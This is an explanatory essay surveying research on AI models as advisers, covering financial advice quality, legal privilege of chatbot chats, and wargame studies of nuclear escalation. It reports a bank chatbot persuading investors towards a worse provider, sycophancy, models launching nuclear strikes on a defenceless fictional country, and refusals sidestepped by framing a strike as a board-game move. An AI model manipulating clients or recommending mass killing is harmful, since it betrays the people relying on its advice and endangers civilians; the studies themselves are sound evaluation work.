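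Other investors consulted people who earned a commission for promoting one provider. These human advisers also steered investors towards the worse provider, but the bank's chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more. In the transcripts, the humans gave clear recommendations about as often as the chatbot and used similar arguments, which doesn't support the idea that conscience held them back. Greubel and colleagues tentatively conclude that the chatbot argued more persuasively, though the model that powered the chatbot also produced the persuasiveness scores. The gap was narrower, but still present, in a smaller comparison with people who worked as financial advisers.

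### Following a model's advice for life

A loyal adviser can still give bad advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, assessed the quality of GPT-5.2's advice by simulating people who follow it all their lives. They first had 1,000 American adults write messages to a model, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. The simulation then took 1,000 imaginary people from age 22 to at most 90, repeating these steps every year:

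1. Take a person's age, income, job status and savings.
2. Choose a message from a survey participant in a similar position and replace the participant's figures with the imaginary person's.
3. Send the message to GPT-5.2 and have a second model turn the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw random events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the stock market, and update the person's finances.

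The researchers compared the results with participants' actual finances and with standard economic theory, which recommends saving enough to keep spending fairly steady through bad years and retirement. In reality, a third of participants owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had under $10,000 in financial assets. In the simulation, nearly everyone invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had built up more than $10,000 by age 30. They moved towards safer investments after about 45, as the theory recommends. The results could have been different, since GPT-5.2 was not designed as a financial adviser and might simply have approved of what people were already doing.

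The advice was much worse after a job loss. Income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. According to the theory, people with that much saved should hardly have cut their spending.

Part of the cause was what people wrote, so a lack of sympathy cannot fully explain this. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives the example of a message that asked only where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. A good human adviser would ask for the missing details. When the researchers supplied full financial details and asked for professional advice in the user's best interest, GPT-5.2 recommended smaller and shorter spending cuts after job losses. Results for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra were similar.

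The quality of the advice also depended on who wrote the messages. The table shows how much less wealth the simulated people had at age 60 when the simulation used only one group's messages.

| Messages from | Compared with messages from | Less wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with lower financial literacy | People with higher financial literacy | 4.1% (about $46,000) | Less invested in shares |
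| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% (about $100,000) | Less saving |
| Women | Men | 4.1% (about $60,000) | Less invested in shares |

To find out why women received different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended investment in diversified funds came from what women and men had written, and one-third from the added sentence alone. Research on human advisers has found both causes too. Advice to hold a lower share of risky investments isn't necessarily worse, but a client should know if she received it because of her gender.

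Choukhmane and colleagues point out that these effects assume people follow the advice. Real people might ignore the advice to save but follow the advice to buy shares.

A model can also give sensible advice on average while paying little attention to the particular client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients. American standards require advice to suit a client's age, income, timescale and need for ready cash as well as the client's attitude to risk. To measure how far the models relied on a single fact, the researchers used this formula:

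concentration = sum of the squares of each fact's share of the influence

GPT-4o's recommendations on shares scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.2 means five facts about the client mattered equally and 1 means only one mattered. In most of the models, the client's stated attitude to risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the influence, and income counted for very little. The newer GPT-5.4 weighted the facts more evenly. Human advisers did not take the same test, so the results don't show whether they consider more of a client's circumstances than the models do.

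### The same clients for 190 advisers

In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared AI models with professionals. They asked 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe to choose one of seven portfolios, from very safe to very risky, for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. The models then chose portfolios for the same clients.

The human advisers' own tastes influenced their advice. Those who held more shares also had real clients who held more shares, and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. The models did not show this pattern when their prompts left out personal details about an adviser, but most recommended safer portfolios than the humans did and responded less to differences between clients.

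King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates, from its final study of nine models, that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI one. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300. These projections depend on assumed returns, and a riskier portfolio is not better for every client. Some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them overall.

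The researchers favour having AI draft the advice and a professional check it, which would also give the client somebody to hold responsible. But clients may trust the arrangement for other reasons. In a field experiment described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), human involvement helped an AI investment service largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing, rather than by convincing customers that it was better. A bank could get that benefit even if the employee approved every draft without reading it.

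### Admitting an embarrassing mistake

Suppose the daughter has used her father's account to pay her own credit card bill. A professional could tell her how to put this right, but she would have to admit it first. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago.

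In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most wanted to explain it to a human when the cause was something like unavoidable medical bills, but not when the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. A second experiment, with 744 people, varied both the embarrassment and how competent the advisers seemed. Either enough embarrassment or a competent enough AI could lead people to choose the AI. In the third, people described embarrassing problems of their own, and justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

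Participants generally considered human advisers more competent, so some were willing to give up expertise to avoid being judged. For them, an adviser that seems to have no opinion of its clients has an advantage, and good advice depends more on hearing about a client's credit card bill than on sympathising with the client.

But an adviser that doesn't judge people may also fail to correct their mistakes. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes a chatbot that So, Lo and Ross designed to challenge people's mistaken beliefs about money. The chatbot had a lasting effect on those beliefs, while an ordinary model was little more effective than a text box asking people to reflect on them. One reason, So thinks, is sycophancy.

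### Who else can read the conversation?

If the daughter told a lawyer about the credit card bill while seeking legal advice, attorney-client privilege would normally keep the conversation out of court. She may not have that protection if she tells a chatbot.

The leading American ruling is *United States v. Heppner*. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, the defendant used Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the separate protection for material prepared for litigation covered the documents. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), neither the court nor the parties had identified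 an earlier case on the question.

Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) sets out the test Rakoff applied. Privilege covers communications between a client and an attorney that are meant to be confidential, are kept confidential, and are made to obtain or provide legal advice. Claude is not an attorney, as Manatt's *Clicking “Ask AI” Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns* notes. The exchanges weren't confidential either. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* quotes Rakoff as saying that the AI "had an express provision that what was submitted was not confidential".

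A company could fix the second problem by promising confidentiality, but the first is harder to fix. Rakoff wrote that privilege depends on a "trusting human relationship" with someone who holds a licence, has fiduciary duties to the client and can be disciplined for misconduct. On this reasoning, the law protects what clients tell a lawyer partly because it can hold the lawyer to account, so making a model more caring or knowledgeable would not be enough for privilege to cover what people tell it.

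The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a publicly available chatbot that the defendant used on his own initiative. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning also extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It suggests that companies reduce the risk by setting up such chatbots as agents of their lawyers and having lawyers supervise their use. The daughter would probably be safer asking her lawyer before typing anything about the account.

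### Who pays for bad legal advice?

A lawyer who passes on a chatbot's mistake is responsible for it. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting, and then standing by, court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

The law is much less settled when people act on a chatbot's advice themselves. The daughter could sue a lawyer for malpractice if he told her the wrong deadline for contesting a claim on her father's estate. If the mistake came from a chatbot, she would first have to persuade a court that its developer owed her a duty of care, and the developer would probably point to terms of use that tell people not to rely on the chatbot for legal advice.

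In *The Case for Fiduciary Duty in AI*, Bell (2025) proposes making language model providers fiduciaries, with duties based on how people actually use the models rather than on disclaimers. The daughter could then sue the provider for careless or disloyal advice. Without such a rule, she might well have to bear the loss herself.

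## Do models respect moral taboos when they advise on war?

A government in a nuclear crisis depends much more on the norms its advisers already hold than on lawsuits or licences to keep them careful, because bad advice could kill millions of people before anyone was held responsible. The norm against using nuclear weapons is therefore a useful test of language models. Their training text contains a great deal about it, and in a simulated war they can often win by breaking it.

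### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint, but the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan to opponents that had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders also came to regard nuclear use as wrong in itself. According to a member of his cabinet, Harry Truman said the day after Nagasaki that he had halted the bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

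Other scholars think leaders worried more about their country's reputation, or about setting a precedent for others. A model could take both into account without feeling anything. But if the taboo depends on horror, an adviser that feels none might know about the taboo and still recommend a strike.

### Three models as national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40. Each turn had four steps:

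1. Both models assessed the situation and their opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The game ended when one side had a large enough lead in territory. The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and other cities.

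In 95% of the games, at least one model reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or above | Threat against cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
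|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons because it also counts threats against cities, which rank above limited strikes, even if nobody fired a weapon. Rates per game are also high partly because each game had many turns. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level in at most 11% of its moves.

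Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. Claude wrote that threatening cities "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons", and it never went further. Gemini threatened an enemy's population centres with the words "we either win together or perish together". It was also the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did in another game.

GPT-5.2 was sometimes more restrained. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Even then, it described one set of strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". It never chose all-out war, but two of its games ended that way because of a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making some nuclear actions more extreme.

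Payne infers that GPT-5.2 had internalised some norm against unrestricted nuclear war, perhaps because human raters had rewarded restraint during training. Its losses in games without deadlines support this, since someone who has internalised a norm keeps to it even when that means losing. But GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, so some of its restraint may have come from bad forecasts. Any such norm also weakened considerably once a deadline made defeat look final.

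### Did the game reward escalation?

The game gave territory to whoever escalated further, and the score counted territory rather than lives. A threat against cities gained its full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Some prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear use. According to one, success required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. Both prompts came from games with deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

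The LessWrong essay objects mainly to the accident rule, under which accidents could only make an action more extreme. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars.

Payne anticipates a related worry, that the Cold War setting steered the models, and notes that all three had the same setting but behaved very differently. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the scoring. But it shows only that some models respond to such incentives more readily than others, not that any of them would escalate without the incentives.

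In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes. They suspect that assigned goals, rather than the models' dispositions, cause the escalation. The question is still open because they ran each version only a few times and had the players write their own moves instead of picking from a list.

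If they are right, models don't seek nuclear war for its own sake. That is only partly reassuring, because a government would normally give its adviser a goal, and a taboo is supposed to limit what people will do to reach their goals.

The texts that models learn from may also explain some of the escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that the classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. Officials tend to express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from those doubts.

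### When the models advise

Payne's models played leaders, but in two later studies models gave advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crises, choosing from five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

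GPT-5.2 took part in this study too, so the same model can look reckless in one test and cautious in another. Part of the contrast comes from counting answers instead of games. If an adviser recommended a strike in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 15 decisions would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

That is still far below Payne's figures, which suggests that the rules and stories of his game made a large difference.

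The advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crises and versions tested. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias.

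Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, set a harsher test in which nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear power, on its last move in a contest with Beta over a resource. Beta had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch would destroy Beta and guarantee victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. In one version Alpha would lose unless it launched, and in another it would win anyway. The table shows how often four of the models launched, out of 30 runs each.

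| Model | Losing, in English | Losing, in Japanese | Winning, in English | Winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always destroyed a defenceless country, even when it gained nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Payne's suggestion that it had partly internalised a norm against unrestricted nuclear war. Claude Opus, by contrast, never launched a strike when it had nothing to gain.

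The effect of Japanese seems to come from the language a model reasons in. With an English prompt about the winning position, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Even in English, Claude Sonnet launched much less often when its reasoning used moral terms (1 of 13 runs) than when it didn't (11 of 17).

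Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked about a nuclear strike directly. This supports the criticism that models behave differently in fiction. But military planners often use games and hypothetical cases, so an official could get past a model's refusal without meaning to.

Models also seem inconsistent about a related norm, that armies should spare civilians whatever their nationality. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested newer models with a conventional weapon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own country's civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude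 Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the other companies' models mostly struck regardless of the victims' nationality.

### How deep is the human taboo?

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played his game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) offers the closest comparison with humans. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a US-China crisis in teams, and had models simulate such teams. The models made broadly similar choices but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. As Jensen and colleagues note, that game had no nuclear options, so it could not test the nuclear taboo.

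Older wargames suggest that experts are usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 games played by American officials and other experts during the Cold War. The players generally avoided nuclear use, even against opponents without nuclear weapons. But the 1983 American game Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The outcome shocked the players and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

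The public seems less reluctant. In a 2013 survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans considered how to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which 20,000 American soldiers would die in an invasion. About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When the strike would kill two million, 48% still did.

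These answers cast doubt on the idea that most people feel a revulsion strong enough to rule out nuclear use. However, a survey's scenario is as fictional as Payne's game, and its respondents don't have to give the order. If the taboo is strongest among the few people who might have to give it, a model trained on everybody's writing could learn a weaker version of the taboo.

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct and character, but also gives his reasoning that a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A model could reason the same way, but it is harder to know whether it would rely on that conclusion when official doctrine called for retaliation.

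### Knowing the taboo without being bound by it

Models can explain the nuclear taboo well. When Claude Opus was losing the game and reasoning in Japanese, it wrote that a nation that chooses genocide to win does not deserve victory, and it accepted defeat. It held back in 57% of those runs, even though this meant losing, compared with 10% when it reasoned in English with the same facts.

This resembles moral performance without reliable moral competence, because the language in which a question is asked doesn't affect whether a country may destroy its neighbour. People have a similar weakness, as Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 when people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five if they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But respondents in the surveys on the use of nuclear weapons mostly changed their minds for reasons that matter morally, such as how many people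 would die, even if they weighed those reasons badly.

The experiments show that a model's restraint can disappear when it has a deadline, a goal and the prospect of losing, and a government in a nuclear crisis would probably have all of these. But they don't show that models would be worse than people in a real crisis, because human leaders might also abandon the taboo under enough pressure. As Payne points out, the world has had only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and the worst crises may have ended before anyone reached that point.

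Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would prevent a model from launching anything, but not from putting a nuclear threat near the top of a list of options. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should not use wargames played with language models to inform policy or crisis decisions without evidence of safety that others can check. For now, Matlin argues, they should use such games to find out how the models fail. Those tests should run the same crisis in several languages, with and without a deadline, and have human experts face it under the same rules.
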